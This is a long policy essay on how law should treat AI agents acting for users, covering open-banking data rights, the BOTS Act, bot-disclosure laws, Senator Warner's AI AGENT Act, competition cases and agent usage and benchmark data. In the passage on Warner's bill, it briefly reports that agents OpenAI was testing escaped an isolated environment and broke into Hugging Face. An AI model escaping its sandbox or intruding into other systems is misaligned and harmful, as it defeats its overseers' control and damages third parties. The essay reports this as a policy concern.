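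Consumer Finance Monitor reported in June 2026 that the CFPB planned to let banks charge after a set number of free requests. Such a limit would matter a lot for AI agents. If each customer got 100 free requests a month, a budgeting app that updates once a day would use about 30, and its maker would pay nothing. An agent that checks every hour whether a salary has arrived would make about 720, and its maker would pay for about 620. The bank could avoid most of that traffic by sending an alert when the salary arrives.

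The CFPB is also reconsidering who may use the customer's right. The statute covers an "agent, trustee, or representative acting on behalf of an individual". Congress wasn't thinking of software, but the maker of an AI agent could argue that it qualifies. The Consumer Bankers Association wants to exclude aggregators because they have a business relationship with the customer, often based on making money from the data, and owe no special duty of loyalty. FDATA, a trade group for aggregators, says a representative is anyone the consumer has clearly authorized. FDATA's reading gives customers more choice, but on its own wouldn't stop a company from getting consent through a screen that few people read.

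In August 2026 the CFPB sent a new proposal to the White House for review without publishing the text, according to Consumer Finance Monitor's *CFPB Sends New Section 1033 Open Banking Proposal to OIRA for Review* (2026). A proposal must go through public comment before it becomes a rule, so there was almost certainly no enforceable federal rule on data access when banks refused payments by agents that October. State officials might try to enforce the 2024 rule, since the court's order binds only the CFPB. New York legislators have introduced a bill with broader data rights and no access fees. A bill in Congress, the GUARD Financial Data Act, would protect password-based scraping but require aggregators to explain its risks and let customers opt out. Banks couldn't refuse access for customers who hadn't opted out.

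Financial data sharing has grown in the United States without an enforceable rule. At least 100 million Americans had authorized another company to access their financial data by 2024, and American Banker's *On the day of a would-be deadline, open banking is in flux* (2026) reports that major banks are still building interfaces. Customer demand was apparently enough to get software connected to banks. But Americans lack PSD2's protection against a bank that raises the price of access or refuses a competitor.

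### The BOTS Act and ticket resellers

In December 2014 a ticket broker bought 1,012 tickets to a U2 concert in New York within a minute, although the limit was four per customer. New York's attorney general described the purchase in a January 2016 report on ticket bots, and Congress passed the Better Online Ticket Sales Act, or BOTS Act, later that year. The act prohibits evading a security measure that a ticket seller uses to enforce purchase limits or keep the buying process fair. It also prohibits selling tickets obtained this way if the reseller took part in the evasion or should have known about it. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) and the states can enforce the act, but fans can't sue under it.

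The FTC brought its first case under the BOTS Act in January 2021, according to Hunton Andrews Kurth's *FTC Brings First BOTS Act Case Against Online Ticket Brokers*. The agency accused three New York brokers of buying more than 150,000 tickets and earning $26.1 million from them. The brokers agreed to $31 million in penalties, but the FTC required them to pay only $3.7 million because they couldn't afford the rest.

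The FTC brought its next case in August 2025, against a Maryland ticket broker called Key Investment Group. The National Consumers League noted that this was only the second enforcement action in nearly a decade. The FTC alleged that Key bought at least 379,776 tickets from Ticketmaster in just over a year for nearly $57 million, then resold some of them for about $64 million. Key allegedly used thousands of fake or purchased accounts, disguised its IP addresses, and collected Ticketmaster's verification codes with SIM boxes, devices that hold many SIM cards at once.

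Key's defence was that it didn't use bots. It argued that human users had bought the tickets with the help of digital tools, according to Pollstar, a concert-industry publication. Judge George Russell rejected this argument on April 29, 2026. He pointed out in *Federal Trade Commission v. Key Investment Group LLC* (U.S. District Court for the District of Maryland, 2026) that despite its name, the act never mentions bots and applies to "any person". Marsha Blackburn, a senator who drafted the act, had told the court the same thing. Russell was only deciding whether the case could continue, so Key may still win. Key has also sued to challenge the FTC's enforcement, and the FTC has failed to get that suit dismissed, according to Law360's *Federal Trade Commission v. Key Investment Group LLC et al*.

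Some popular events make evasion very profitable. Russell's opinion includes an allegation that Key used 49 accounts to buy 273 tickets to one Taylor Swift concert and made $119,227. Russell calls this revenue, but also lists $20,901 for 1,530 Bruce Springsteen tickets, which is less than $14 each, so both amounts are probably profit. At about $437 in profit per Swift ticket, a broker could afford many phone cards.

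The penalties haven't been high or frequent enough to offset this. The 2021 defendants paid about 14% of what the FTC said they took in, and most brokers could expect never to face a case. Taylor Kurth, one of Key's executives, had already signed a 2018 agreement with Washington State over software for evading Ticketmaster's controls. The FTC alleges that he and Key continued to get around Ticketmaster's purchase rules anyway.

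Ticketmaster may also have had a reason to tolerate evasion, because it earns fees when brokers buy tickets and again when they resell them on its site. The FTC sued Ticketmaster and its parent company, Live Nation, in September 2025. According to PYMNTS, the FTC's complaint says Ticketmaster identified Key and other brokers as early as 2018 but warned internally of a "serious negative economic impact" if it enforced its limits more strictly. The companies reply that Congress wrote the act to help ticket sellers fight resellers, as Reuters reported in *Ticketmaster seeks to end US FTC’s ticket resale case* (Godoy, 2026).

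A ban on AI agents works badly when it relies on checks by websites that profit from the agents' traffic. Amazon has good commercial reasons to look for Muse, but a social network that sells advertising may have less reason to find agent-run accounts that keep real users reading and replying.

The act could also apply to a fan who has an agent buy two tickets, even if the limit allows that many. If the agent solved a CAPTCHA meant to keep software out of the queue, the FTC could argue that it had evaded a security measure. But the FTC would have little reason to bring such a case, since the law is meant to stop people from hoarding tickets.

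### California's duty to disclose a bot

California passed its bot disclosure law, SB 1001, in 2018, after automated accounts drew attention in the 2016 election. The law took effect in July 2019. An early version would have required platforms to investigate and remove undisclosed bots. EFF objected that people would use the reporting system to silence human speakers, and legislators removed that requirement. The final law applies only to the person using the bot.

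It also applies only to a narrow kind of deception. The operator must intend to mislead someone in California about the bot's artificial identity, in order to knowingly deceive that person about the content of the message and thereby encourage a purchase or sale or influence a vote. An operator who clearly and conspicuously discloses that the account is a bot is not liable.

Suppose a mattress company uses an account named Dana to pose as a customer and praise a mattress. If the company falsely claims that Dana slept on it, the law probably applies. If the posts only give the correct price and dimensions, the company can argue that it deceived nobody about the content, even though readers took Dana for a person. A law like this would not have covered most of the Zurich researchers' Reddit comments, because the researchers were trying to change opinions, usually without a sale or an election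 involved.

California's attorney general doesn't appear to have brought any public case under the state's bot disclosure law. Some companies may have added labels because of it, but nobody seems to have measured how many. To enforce the law against an unlabelled account, an investigator has to find the operator and prove what that person intended. A company can comply by adding one line of text. The law therefore mostly affects businesses that were willing to disclose anyway.

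The law's definition of a bot is also becoming outdated. It covers an account whose actions or posts are all, or substantially all, "not the result of a person". If a seller writes half of their messages and has an agent negotiate in the other half, the account probably isn't a bot under this definition, so the seller may not have to tell the buyer that they are talking to software.

A 2025 California bill, AB 410, would have required bots to identify themselves at the start of a conversation, whatever their operators intended, but legislators didn't pass it that year. They did pass SB 243, a separate law on companion chatbots, which took effect in January 2026. It requires a notice if a reasonable person would think the chatbot was human, and it lets people harmed by a violation sue. This rule is much easier to enforce than one based on intent, because a court can look at the conversation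 and the plaintiff doesn't have to prove a motive.

### What would work for AI agents?

| | Bank data in Europe | BOTS Act | California's 2018 law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who must identify themselves | The licensed company, whenever it connects | Buyers, if the ticket seller's checks require it | A bot's operator, in sales or elections, to avoid liability for deception |
| Who pays | Banks build the interfaces; companies pay for licences and insurance | Ticket sellers pay for their defences, and taxpayers for enforcement | Operators, though a label costs little |
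| Who bears the loss | The bank refunds unauthorized payments, then recovers from the company at fault | Mostly fans, who pay more | Mostly the person deceived |
| Whether the rule outlived new techniques | Yes, with several revisions | Yes, because it doesn't define a bot | Only in part, because accounts now mix human and automated messages |

The wording of the BOTS Act is a useful model for laws on AI agents because a ban on evading a four-ticket limit makes sense whether the buyer uses a script, a language model or a group of people with phones. California's definition of a bot depends on how much of an account's activity is automated, which outsiders have difficulty measuring and operators can easily change.

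Any shop could also copy the European payment step, and offer separate permissions for reading and buying, without a licensing system. Other parts of PSD2 depend on banking being a licensed industry. Banks already had supervisors who could hear complaints about refused access, and refunds work partly because the companies must hold insurance or funds. Payment accounts are also fairly similar, so one set of rules can cover balances and transfers at thousands of banks. No regulator licenses companies to use airline accounts, forums and shops on a customer's behalf, and a standard list of permitted actions for all of them would be much harder to write.

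Licensing would also favour large makers of agents. Meta and OpenAI could pay for certificates and insurance, but a person running OpenClaw at home realistically couldn't. Many small budgeting apps solve this problem by connecting through a licensed aggregator. An agent developer could do the same, but would then depend on the aggregator's prices and its willingness to accept responsibility for software the user can change.

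## Should the law make websites admit agents, or keep them out?

European law requires banks to let in a customer's software in some circumstances, but American shops, airlines and social networks mostly decide for themselves whether to admit agents, within limits set by cases such as *Amazon v. Perplexity*. Some scholars and one senator want to give users a legal right to send an agent. Others want sites to keep the power to refuse agents, or want the law to restrict agents directly.

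A patients' support group is a hard case for all of these proposals. Suppose a patient with multiple sclerosis belongs to a private group on a large social network. Typing has become painful, so the patient asks an agent to read new threads, point out anything useful and post replies from the patient's account. The patient is entitled to do all of this without an agent. But the other members wrote about their symptoms, drugs and marriages for fellow patients, and the agent's maker would receive a copy of their posts.

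### The argument for a right to delegate

Pattison and colleagues propose three principles: delegation, transparency and proportional restriction. Under the delegation principle, a user who may access a service may ordinarily send an authenticated agent instead, with a strong presumption against blocking it. They compare the agent to a person who makes medical decisions for a patient who can't. That person exercises the patient's authority rather than their own, so a hospital that ignores them ignores the patient. They also compare the agent to a browser, since a site shouldn't make access depend on which browser a visitor prefers.

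One objection to making websites admit agents is that websites can already forbid customers from sharing an account with another person. Pattison and colleagues answer that a friend who borrows a subscription might otherwise have paid for one, while an AI agent would not have. This answer works for subscriptions but less well for shops, because the agent's maker can learn what the customer considered buying, or earn a commission for steering the sale. Pattison and colleagues would treat an agent that collects training data for its maker as exceeding its authority, but the site would have trouble detecting it.

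Under the transparency principle, sites would have to disclose which agents they block and why, and agents would have to identify themselves and the user they act for. Where a person could visit anonymously, the agent would only need to show that somebody had authorized it. Customers could then tell a deliberate ban from a faulty filter, and agents would not be allowed to pose as ordinary browsers.

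The principle of proportional restriction lets sites refuse agents to prevent concrete harm. The evidence can come from actual incidents or from security tests that show a credible way for the harm to happen. A restriction then has to pass three tests:

1. It must be rationally connected to its aim.
2. It must be necessary, meaning that no milder restriction would achieve the same aim.
3. Its costs must not outweigh its benefits.

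A bank might forbid all transfers by outside agents, for example. The ban is clearly connected to preventing theft, but it probably fails the second test, because requiring the customer's approval in the bank's own app would be less restrictive. If approval weren't safe enough, the third test would be whether the losses prevented by the ban justify the inconvenience to customers.

Pattison and colleagues accept server load, fraud, safety and other people's privacy as reasons for a restriction. They reject restrictions meant to lock in customers or protect a site's own agent from competition. They also doubt that a site may block agents to protect its advertising, since the law lets people use ad blockers. But a website may turn away visitors who use ad blockers, and some do. The comparison therefore supports a right to use such tools more than a duty on websites to serve the people who use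 them.

Pattison and colleagues list support groups among the spaces that may keep agents out, though they consider this exceptional and want a concrete justification. In the patient's case, a ban on agents reading the group would probably pass the three tests, because no milder rule would keep members' stories from the agent's maker. A ban on posting is harder to justify if the patient dictates every word and the agent only enters it. The group has a better argument if the agent composes the replies itself, since members came to hear about other patients' experiences.

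Matt Boulos, a co-author of the paper and head of policy at Imbue, makes a broader argument from liberty in *Digital Freedom Depends on Access Rights* (Boulos, 2025). He compares the power of large platforms to that of private governments and presents loyal agents as a way for individuals to resist that power. He doesn't expect competition to solve the problem, because blocking is common across the industry and a customer who leaves one platform will meet the same rule at the next. Walmart and Best Buy admit Muse while Amazon doesn't, which is some evidence against this. His argument is stronger for banks and social networks, which customers can't easily leave.

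### Senator Warner's AI AGENT Act

On June 29, 2026, Mark Warner, a Democratic senator from Virginia, published a draft of the *AI AGENT Act of 2026* (Office of Senator Mark Warner, 2026). It would give users of large online platforms the right to appoint a "custodial user agent", which is software that the user has expressly authorized to act on the platform. The authorization would be limited in scope, and the user could revoke it. The agent could manage the user's purchases, posts, account settings and other interactions "on the same terms as a user".

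The draft covers consumer services in communications, retail and information, including social media, personal finance and AI itself. A service counts as large if it had more than 50 million American customers or subscribers in any month of the past year. The process would work like this:

1. The agent's provider registers with the FTC, which may accept the provider's own declaration that it complies. The FTC, or an independent body that it recognizes, then has 180 days to evaluate the registration.
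2. The platform maintains an interface for agents on fair, reasonable and nondiscriminatory terms. If the platform's own agent has a connection, competing agents must get one that works equally well.
3. The platform may set limits on traffic and charge for use beyond them, in proportion to its costs and risks. Warner's office, in *AI AGENT Act Section-by-Section*, gives the example of an agent that checks a price thousands of times an hour.
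4. The platform publishes its security and privacy standards. If it refuses an agent under them, it must explain why, report the refusal to the FTC and give the provider a short period, provisionally 14 days, to fix the problem. The agent can stay locked out during that time, and the provider can appeal to the FTC.

A platform could also refuse an agent whose provider hasn't registered, one that repeatedly facilitates fraud, or one whose user has withdrawn consent.

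In return, agents would owe their users duties like those of a trustee. They would have to follow the user's directions, act with ordinary care, keep records and avoid benefiting themselves at the user's expense. They couldn't use the data for advertising or profiling, and no contract could waive these duties. The FTC could remove a provider that broke them, and each affected user would count as a separate violation when fines were calculated.

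The draft also treats a person who runs an agent for their own use as a provider. Someone running OpenClaw at home would have to register with the FTC to use the new interface. Self-declaration might reduce registration to a short form, but a hobbyist would still take on a provider's legal duties.

Warner introduced the U.S. Senate's *AI AGENT Act of 2026* (2026), S. 5051, on July 21, and it went to the Senate Committee on Commerce, Science, and Transportation. He is its only sponsor, and the bill is still far from becoming law. An analysis by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) finds that it leaves several important matters open, including when an agent can legally bind its user and who pays if an agent misreads "book a good hotel" and reserves a very expensive room. The June draft would only set up a working group of agencies to propose ways to prevent harm from fraud, misuse and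 honest mistakes.

Davis Wright Tremaine also points out that the bill doesn't address agents that control the user's own browser. The bill assumes that agents will use a separate interface, where the platform can check their registration. Comet would get no clear protection unless Perplexity rebuilt it to use that interface.

On the day Warner introduced the bill, OpenAI disclosed that agents it was testing had escaped an isolated environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Warner cited the incident when presenting the bill. The incident is a good reason to let platforms set security conditions, but registration wouldn't have stopped those agents, because no user had sent them and they didn't request access. Tech Policy Press's *Senator Warner Makes a First Foray into Agentic AI Regulation* argues that the privacy, security and other safeguards such a law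 would need don't exist yet.

The June draft has no exemption for support groups. If the group is on Facebook, the patient would have a right to let an agent manage their posts there. Facebook could refuse the agent to protect other members' data, but only under published standards that the FTC could review. The draft's ban on using "user data" for advertising would also protect those members, because the term covers information about any identifiable person. The draft doesn't say whether the group's moderators could ban agents themselves. An independent patients' forum with 20,000 members could refuse every agent, since it falls far below the 50 million threshold. The rules would therefore depend on the host's size, although the patients have the same interest in privacy on both sites.

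### The argument for letting sites refuse

A website's owner pays for the servers, deals with fraud and sets the terms that customers accept. In *The Coming Fight to Define the Agentic Web*, an article for the American Enterprise Institute, Will Rinehart (2026) objects that a duty to admit agents would override those private contracts and force companies to rebuild their systems before technical standards are settled.

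Rinehart also doubts the comparison with a human assistant. A personal shopper works at human speed, while a user can run many copies of an agent in parallel. For example, a restaurant can take bookings without a deposit because few people will bother to reserve 20 tables and cancel 19, but an agent could do it in a minute. The restaurant could prevent this by limiting bookings per customer, without excluding agents, but it would have to anticipate the problem, and a right of access would leave it less time to learn about such problems.

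In February 2026, Rinehart favoured letting companies experiment instead of imposing a mandate. He noted that most retailers weren't following eBay's ban, and that Google had developed a shopping protocol with Shopify, Etsy, Wayfair, Target and Walmart. The retailers that later admitted Muse fit his prediction, but the banks' refusals that autumn make it less likely that the market will open everywhere without intervention.

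American competition law generally supports a site's right to refuse access. The main precedent is *Verizon v. Trinko* (2004). A 1996 law required Verizon to share its local telephone network with competitors. A law firm that bought service from one of those competitors claimed that Verizon had violated antitrust law by serving them badly in order to keep its own customers. The Supreme Court rejected the claim, reasoning that forcing a company to share what makes it successful can discourage both the company and its rivals from investing, and that judges are poorly suited to setting the terms of sharing.

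*Aspen Skiing* (1985) is a narrow exception. A company that owned three of the four ski areas in Aspen stopped offering a joint ticket with the owner of the fourth, and wouldn't sell its rival lift tickets even at full price. The Court held the company liable because it had ended a profitable arrangement, apparently just to hurt a competitor. Amazon never had such an arrangement with Perplexity's shopping agent, so its position looks much more like Verizon's.

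Pattison and colleagues concede that *Trinko* would probably defeat a suit to force a platform to admit agents. They want new legislation, which *Trinko* doesn't prevent. Congress has required a company to share before, in the 1996 telephone law. They also see a smaller role for the FTC under existing law. A site that sells subscriptions while secretly degrading customers' agents may be deceiving those customers. A site that redesigns its pages only to break competing agents might resemble C.R. Bard, a medical company that altered its biopsy gun so that other companies' needles no longer fitted. But appeals courts have recently struck down major FTC rules, so Pattison and colleagues don't expect the agency to create a general right of access on its own.

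If sites have a right to refuse agents, the network decides whether agents can enter the patient's support group. It could ban them immediately without having to prove anything, but it could also ban every agent except its own and let that one read the group. This right protects the site's owner, whose interests may differ from those of the people in the group.

### Investment and the power to veto

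Zhang and Xu use an economic model to examine who should have the final say over delegated agents. In the model, the user, the agent's provider and the platform each invest before they bargain over the gains. The user learns to supervise the agent, the provider adapts it to the site, and the platform pays for security and servers. Much of this investment is wasted if the relationship ends.

If a website can veto agents, developers may not build some that would be worth more than they cost. As a simplified example, suppose a developer can spend $1 million adapting an agent to an airline's site, and this would create $1.6 million in value. If the airline can block the agent afterwards, neither side gets anything without the other, so they might split the value equally. The developer expects $800,000, which is less than the cost, so it never builds the agent. Economists call this a hold-up problem.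 Now suppose the law protects access, and the developer and its users could obtain $1.4 million of the value without the airline's cooperation. They would get that amount plus half of the remaining $200,000, or $1.5 million in total, and the agent would be worth building.

The calculation leaves out harm to everyone else. If the agent also costs other people $700,000 in fraud and privacy losses, the developer still makes a profit even though society is worse off. Zhang and Xu therefore compare three arrangements.

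| Arrangement | Main advantage | Main problem | The patients' group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Platform control | The site can protect its systems and other users | Users and developers invest too little | The network can exclude the agent for any reason |
| User control | The site can't hold developers to ransom | Providers invest too little in safety | The patient can send the agent whatever the others want |
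| Certified delegation | Safe agents get protected access | Someone has to write and check the standard | The agent gets in if it meets a standard that protects other members |

They favour certified delegation. To be certified, an agent would have to show that it has the user's permission, keeps records, respects traffic limits, collects little data and meets a security standard. Platforms couldn't refuse a certified agent merely because it is automated, but they could exclude uncertified ones. Warner's bill would work in much the same way.

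In Zhang and Xu's simulations, certification wastes less value than either alternative. They chose the parameters to illustrate the mechanism and did not estimate them from a real dispute, so the results show that the argument is coherent but not how large the benefit would be. The result also depends on the quality of the certificate. A weak standard would give harmful agents legally protected access, and an expensive one would favour large makers, as licensing does.

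In the model, user control does better when most of the value comes from the agent and the user's own work. Platform control does better when harm to third parties dominates, including harm to the privacy of people's social connections. On that reasoning, a right to delegate suits an airline account well but a patients' group poorly.

### The order to reopen WhatsApp

European competition authorities have already forced a large platform to admit AI assistants, though as services for people to contact. WhatsApp once let people message services such as ChatGPT as they would message a shop. In October 2025, Meta kept its own assistant there but changed its business terms to exclude other companies' general-purpose assistants, according to the law firm Steptoe's *Must Meta open WhatsApp to competing AI assistants*.

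That December, Italy's competition authority ordered Meta to suspend the policy, and the European Commission opened its own investigation. In January 2026, Brazil's competition authority issued an order similar to Italy's. Meta offered in March to admit competitors for a fee, and in May offered a free month, as Hancock reports in *Meta Gets EU Antitrust Order to Open WhatsApp to Rival AI Chatbots*. The Commission considered the fee equivalent to the original ban.

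On June 9 the Commission ordered Meta to restore rival AI chatbots' free access to WhatsApp, to prevent serious and irreparable harm to competition (European Commission, *Commission imposes interim measures on Meta to preserve free access to WhatsApp*, 2026). The order lasts until the Commission's investigation ends or June 2029 at the latest, and Meta risks a fine of up to 10% of its annual revenue if it disobeys (Kelvin Chan, Associated Press, *EU orders Meta to restore WhatsApp access for rival AI chatbots*, 2026). The Commission hasn't yet decided whether Meta broke the law.

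Meta said it would appeal, complaining that OpenAI and other very large companies would get for free a service that ordinary European businesses pay for. This is a fair objection to free access, but it doesn't justify a ban, and Meta could have proposed a fee tied to its costs. Competition commissioner Teresa Ribera said the fee Meta did offer was too high for competitors to sustain, but gave no details. In the full decision, the Commission also rejected Meta's arguments that assistants didn't need WhatsApp and that technical pressures justified excluding them, according to MLex's *Meta’s interim order over AI assistants published by EU Commission*.

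The order would not help the patient, because it concerns assistants that have their own business accounts and answer people who choose to message them. It doesn't let an agent operate somebody's personal account or enter a group on that person's behalf. It also rests on Meta's suspected dominance, so it creates no duty for a smaller messaging service. But it shows that intervention is much easier under European law than under American law after *Trinko*. An American plaintiff would probably have to argue that Meta acted like the ski company in Aspen by withdrawing access it had previously given.

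### China's dispute over phone agents

In China, the conflict has been over agents that operate a phone. In December 2025, ByteDance and the phone maker ZTE released a test phone with an assistant called Doubao, which could read the screen and tap buttons in other companies' apps. It could compare a product's price in several shopping apps and prepare the order, without an agreement with the shops. Within days, users reported that WeChat had logged them out or blocked their logins. Tencent, which owns WeChat, said it had taken no special action and that existing security checks might have been responsible. ByteDance stopped the assistant from using WeChat, then restricted its use in financial apps and some games.

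The phone's owner had given permission, as Comet's users had, but the apps' owners had not. A Chinese precedent on data favours the apps' owners. In 2016 a Beijing court ruled against Maimai, a professional network that had taken user information from the social network Weibo. The court reasoned that an outside company using Weibo's interface needed permission from both the platform and the user. Maimai had used the data to build a competing service, so the ruling doesn't settle whether a person may let a phone assistant press buttons in WeChat. If courts extended it that far, the patient would need the network's consent to use the agent at all, even to post dictated text.

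### Proposals to restrict agents by law

Some critics want to limit agents wherever they operate. The AI researcher Margaret Mitchell and three colleagues at Hugging Face take one of the strictest positions in *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not Be Developed* (2025). They rank systems by how much control the user gives up, from a model that only produces text to an agent that can write and run its own code without human limits. They argue that the risks to people grow at each step, since errors in privacy, security or accuracy can combine when nobody checks them. To show why people should stay involved, they cite a 1980 false alarm in which American computers reported incoming Soviet missiles and people found the mistake by checking other systems.

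They object to full autonomy but accept that agents with less of it can be useful. They would clearly allow an agent that waits for the patient to approve each reply. Pattison and colleagues respond that they also want agents to stay within a limited authority, so the two positions conflict less than their titles suggest. The two sides disagree mostly about the many agents in between, such as one that answers members overnight under general instructions.

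Other proposals would forbid AI from passing as human. The philosopher Daniel Dennett argued in *The Atlantic* in 2023 that governments should outlaw "counterfeit people" as they outlaw counterfeit money, with severe penalties for those who make them or pass them on, because people need to trust that they are dealing with each other. The historian Yuval Noah Harari has proposed a milder rule that would require an AI to disclose that it is an AI. Both proposals apply most clearly to agent-run accounts with invented identities. The patient is a real person, but if the agent writes the replies, members who think they are comforting a fellow sufferer may be talking to software. Labeling the replies as AI-written would satisfy Harari's rule and probably Dennett's.

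Senator Josh Hawley announced a bill in September 2026 that would make AI companies liable for reckless design and users liable for reckless deployment. It would also make clear that criminal penalties for hacking apply to companies or users that deploy an agent to commit crimes. Paul Ohm, a Georgetown law professor, told Hawley's subcommittee that hacking laws can be hard to apply because they require intent (Roll Call, *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents*, 2026). He encouraged Congress to adopt strict liability for developers, which wouldn't require proof of fault.

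Liability could help in a situation that *Amazon v. Perplexity* leaves uncovered, in which a website may suffer a loss from an intrusion nobody intended. It works less well for the support group. If the agent repeats one member's diagnosis in a public thread, that member is harmed but may struggle to put a monetary value on the harm or prove which agent was responsible. Strict liability would remove the need to prove recklessness, but it would not solve those problems.

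Another Hawley bill, the U.S. Senate's *S. 3062* (2026), the GUARD Act, would require AI chatbots to verify users' ages and make certain disclosures. The Judiciary Committee sent an amended version to the full Senate in May 2026. The bill mainly addresses people who knowingly open a chatbot, so it is a poor fit for group members who encounter an agent without choosing to.

None of these proposals would impose a general ban on customers letting an agent log in to their accounts. The registration in Warner's bill comes closest to a licence, but platforms could choose whether to refuse unregistered agents. The bill protects only agents that a user has authorized, so an agent that opens an account for itself would gain no right to be admitted. The bill wouldn't ban such accounts either, so social networks could still admit, label or remove them, as they can now.

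### Europe's duty to disclose an AI

The European Union has enacted a version of Harari's rule. Article 50 of its AI Act requires providers to design AI systems that interact directly with people so that users are informed they are dealing with an AI, unless this is obvious. The duty has applied since August 2, 2026. The Commission's November 2025 proposal to delay other parts of the act did not postpone this duty.

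California's 2018 law applies only when someone intends to deceive, and only in sales and elections. The European rule has neither limit, so it would cover an agent that argues about politics on Reddit. It also applies to open-source systems, which the act exempts from many other duties, but a person running an open-source agent at home could remove the notice from the code.

China's rules on labelling AI-generated content, in force since September 2025, require users who post such content on a platform to declare it, and require platforms to look for signs of undeclared material. The rules cover a person who copies a chatbot's text by hand, whom the European duty on interactive systems probably wouldn't cover.

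In the patients' group, the European disclosure duty most clearly covers an agent that talks with other members. If the agent only drafts messages that the patient checks and posts, or only reads the threads and summarizes them for the patient, it arguably never interacts with the group, so no notice is necessary. The duty therefore does little for members who object more to an agent reading their posts than to it replying. European data-protection law is more relevant to them, because it gives health information special protection and can apply to the company that processes it, whether or not the company's agent posts anything.

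## How much usefulness does each restriction cost?

The case for a legal right to send an agent depends partly on what people lose without that right. If people mostly use agents to read public pages, they lose little when agents are kept out of accounts, but they lose a lot if they mostly use agents in their email. A user loses nothing when a site blocks an agent that would have failed at the task anyway.

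### What people ask agents to do

The most detailed evidence comes from *The Adoption and Usage of AI Agents* (Yang, Yonack and colleagues, 2025), which classifies the requests that 100,000 people made to Comet's agent between July and October 2025. Five of the paper's six authors work at Perplexity, which makes Comet.

The paper doesn't report how many requests needed a login, but its list of the most-used websites allows a rough estimate. About 49% of requests went to sites that people mostly use while signed in. These were Google Docs and its sister products (12%), email services (11%), LinkedIn (9%), and the other social networks, messaging services, course sites and work tools on the list. Another 15% went to YouTube, Amazon, Google Maps and GitHub, which are useful without an account. The remaining 36% went to smaller sites not on the list. A logged-out agent probably couldn't have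 handled about half of these requests, and perhaps more.

The same data give a rough upper limit for several kinds of state-changing action. One request can include several tasks, so adding up the shares may count some requests twice.

| What the user asked the agent to do | Share of requests, at most |
|---|---|
| Buy something, book travel or a restaurant, or trade stocks | 1.3% |
| Post, react, send a message or complete a job application | 10.5% |
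| Change the user's own documents, files, calendar, mailbox or settings | 20.4% |

These figures leave out help with course exercises, the most common task at 9.4%, because the study doesn't report how often the agent submitted the answers.

Purchases are rare, but people may still want agents to make them. Comet users asked for flight searches about ten times as often as flight bookings (2.55% of requests against 0.26%). Some users probably preferred to make the payment themselves, and others may have learned that the agent was bad at booking. Agents can also leave the last step to the user. Travel Weekly's *AGENTIC AI TURNS SEARCHES TO SALES* reports that ChatGPT agent had the user take over for payment.

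Comet's early users were not typical of the public. People who work in digital technology made up 28% of those who used the agent, and use was higher in richer countries. Comet also runs in a browser where the user is often already signed in, which makes tasks inside accounts easier to request. The study counts requests without measuring their value, and one rebooked flight may matter more to someone than twenty video searches.

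Use of agents at work is growing quickly. *The Shift to Agentic AI* (2026) examines Codex, an OpenAI agent that began as a programming tool and now also drafts documents, analyses data and coordinates communication. Among active users of ChatGPT and Codex at organizations outside OpenAI, the share using Codex rose from almost zero in August 2025 to about 17%, according to Axios' *AI agents are here for real this time* (2026). Much of this work probably involves files and code, so limits on website logins may affect it less, though nobody seems to have measured this directly. Evidence about which environments agents enter is limited, according to *How are AI agents used?* (2026), a study of 177,000 tools built for agents.

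### How often do agents finish the job?

Completion rates depend heavily on the test. *ClawBench* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 153 everyday tasks, such as placing an order, booking an appointment or applying for a job, on 144 live websites. Its software intercepted the final request before it reached the site, so no real order went through. The best of eight models, Claude Sonnet 4.6, completed 33.3% of the tasks.

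Newer models do much better on other tests of browser use. In Browser Use's *Claude Fable Sets High Score on BU Bench*, Claude Fable 5 completed 80% of 100 tasks on live websites. Tabbit's *Claude Fable 5.1 Official Release* (2026) reports that Fable 5.1 completed 82% of Browserbase's hardest browser tasks, against 57% for Fable 5. Browser Use and Browserbase sell tools for browser agents. Their tests also mix reading with form filling, while every *ClawBench* task ends in a submission, so better models explain only part of the gap between these scores and those on *ClawBench*.

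An agent can reach the final step of a task and still submit the wrong thing. TIGER-Lab's public *ClawBench* leaderboard had only one entry for a newer set of 130 tasks as of May 2026. That agent sent the right kind of final request in 63 tasks, but the contents met the user's instructions in only 24. If the benchmark hadn't intercepted these requests, the agent might have sent dozens of wrong orders and forms.

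### How many tasks fail because a site blocks the agent?

Zhang and colleagues read 26 of Sonnet 4.6's failures and found anti-bot checks in eight and trouble with logging in or signing up in five. If that small sample is representative, anti-bot checks were a factor in about a fifth of all 153 tasks. In one run, an agent using another model tried to apply for a flat on the property site Zillow and was asked to press and hold a button to prove it was human. It recognized the check but couldn't get past it, then moved to a different rental site, where it submitted nothing.

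The true share of everyday tasks that sites block could be higher, because *ClawBench* excluded tasks that require a government ID or a code sent to a phone. The agent also failed for other reasons. In seven of the 26 failures, it nearly finished the task but never pressed the final button, and in four it chose the wrong product.

Figures from other tests are hard to compare with these. *WebFovea* (2026) reports that 16 of 100 tasks used sites its authors couldn't reach from their network, for whatever reason, and that about six ran into structural limits, including CAPTCHAs. *Emergence WebVoyager* (2026) notes that some evaluations count a CAPTCHA as a failure and others don't report it, which makes their scores hard to compare.

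A score that leaves out blocked sites measures the agent's skill, but users care about the lower score that includes them. That score can fall when a large site changes its policy, even if the agent improves. All of these results except the one from *WebFovea* predate the blocks by Amazon and the banks in autumn 2026.

### Why can't an agent book a flight?

Alex Imas and Andrey Fradkin asked this question in a January 2026 essay on their Substack newsletter, Ghosts of Electricity. Their argument has a technical part and a legal part, and PPC Land describes it in detail.

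Airline websites are hard for agents to use partly because airlines design them for people. A seat map changes as the pointer moves over it, some prices appear only after a click, and seats disappear as other customers buy them. Imas and Fradkin watched the agent in OpenAI's Atlas browser try to book a flight, and it made errors and took much longer than a person would have.

They think the legal part is harder to solve, because a site can forbid robots in its terms and, under *Power Ventures*, revoke an agent's permission. It can then offer its own agent and refuse any that users bring. Imas and Fradkin call a site's own agents "bowling-shoe agents", after the shoes a bowling alley supplies to its customers. A site that earns money from sponsored listings has little reason to let in an independent agent that ignores them.

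They therefore propose a right to use an agent on any site the user may enter, subject to four conditions. The agent must work through the user's own browser and credentials, act only at the user's direction, identify itself as that user's agent, and collect no more data than the transaction requires. Sites could still set security standards for agents.

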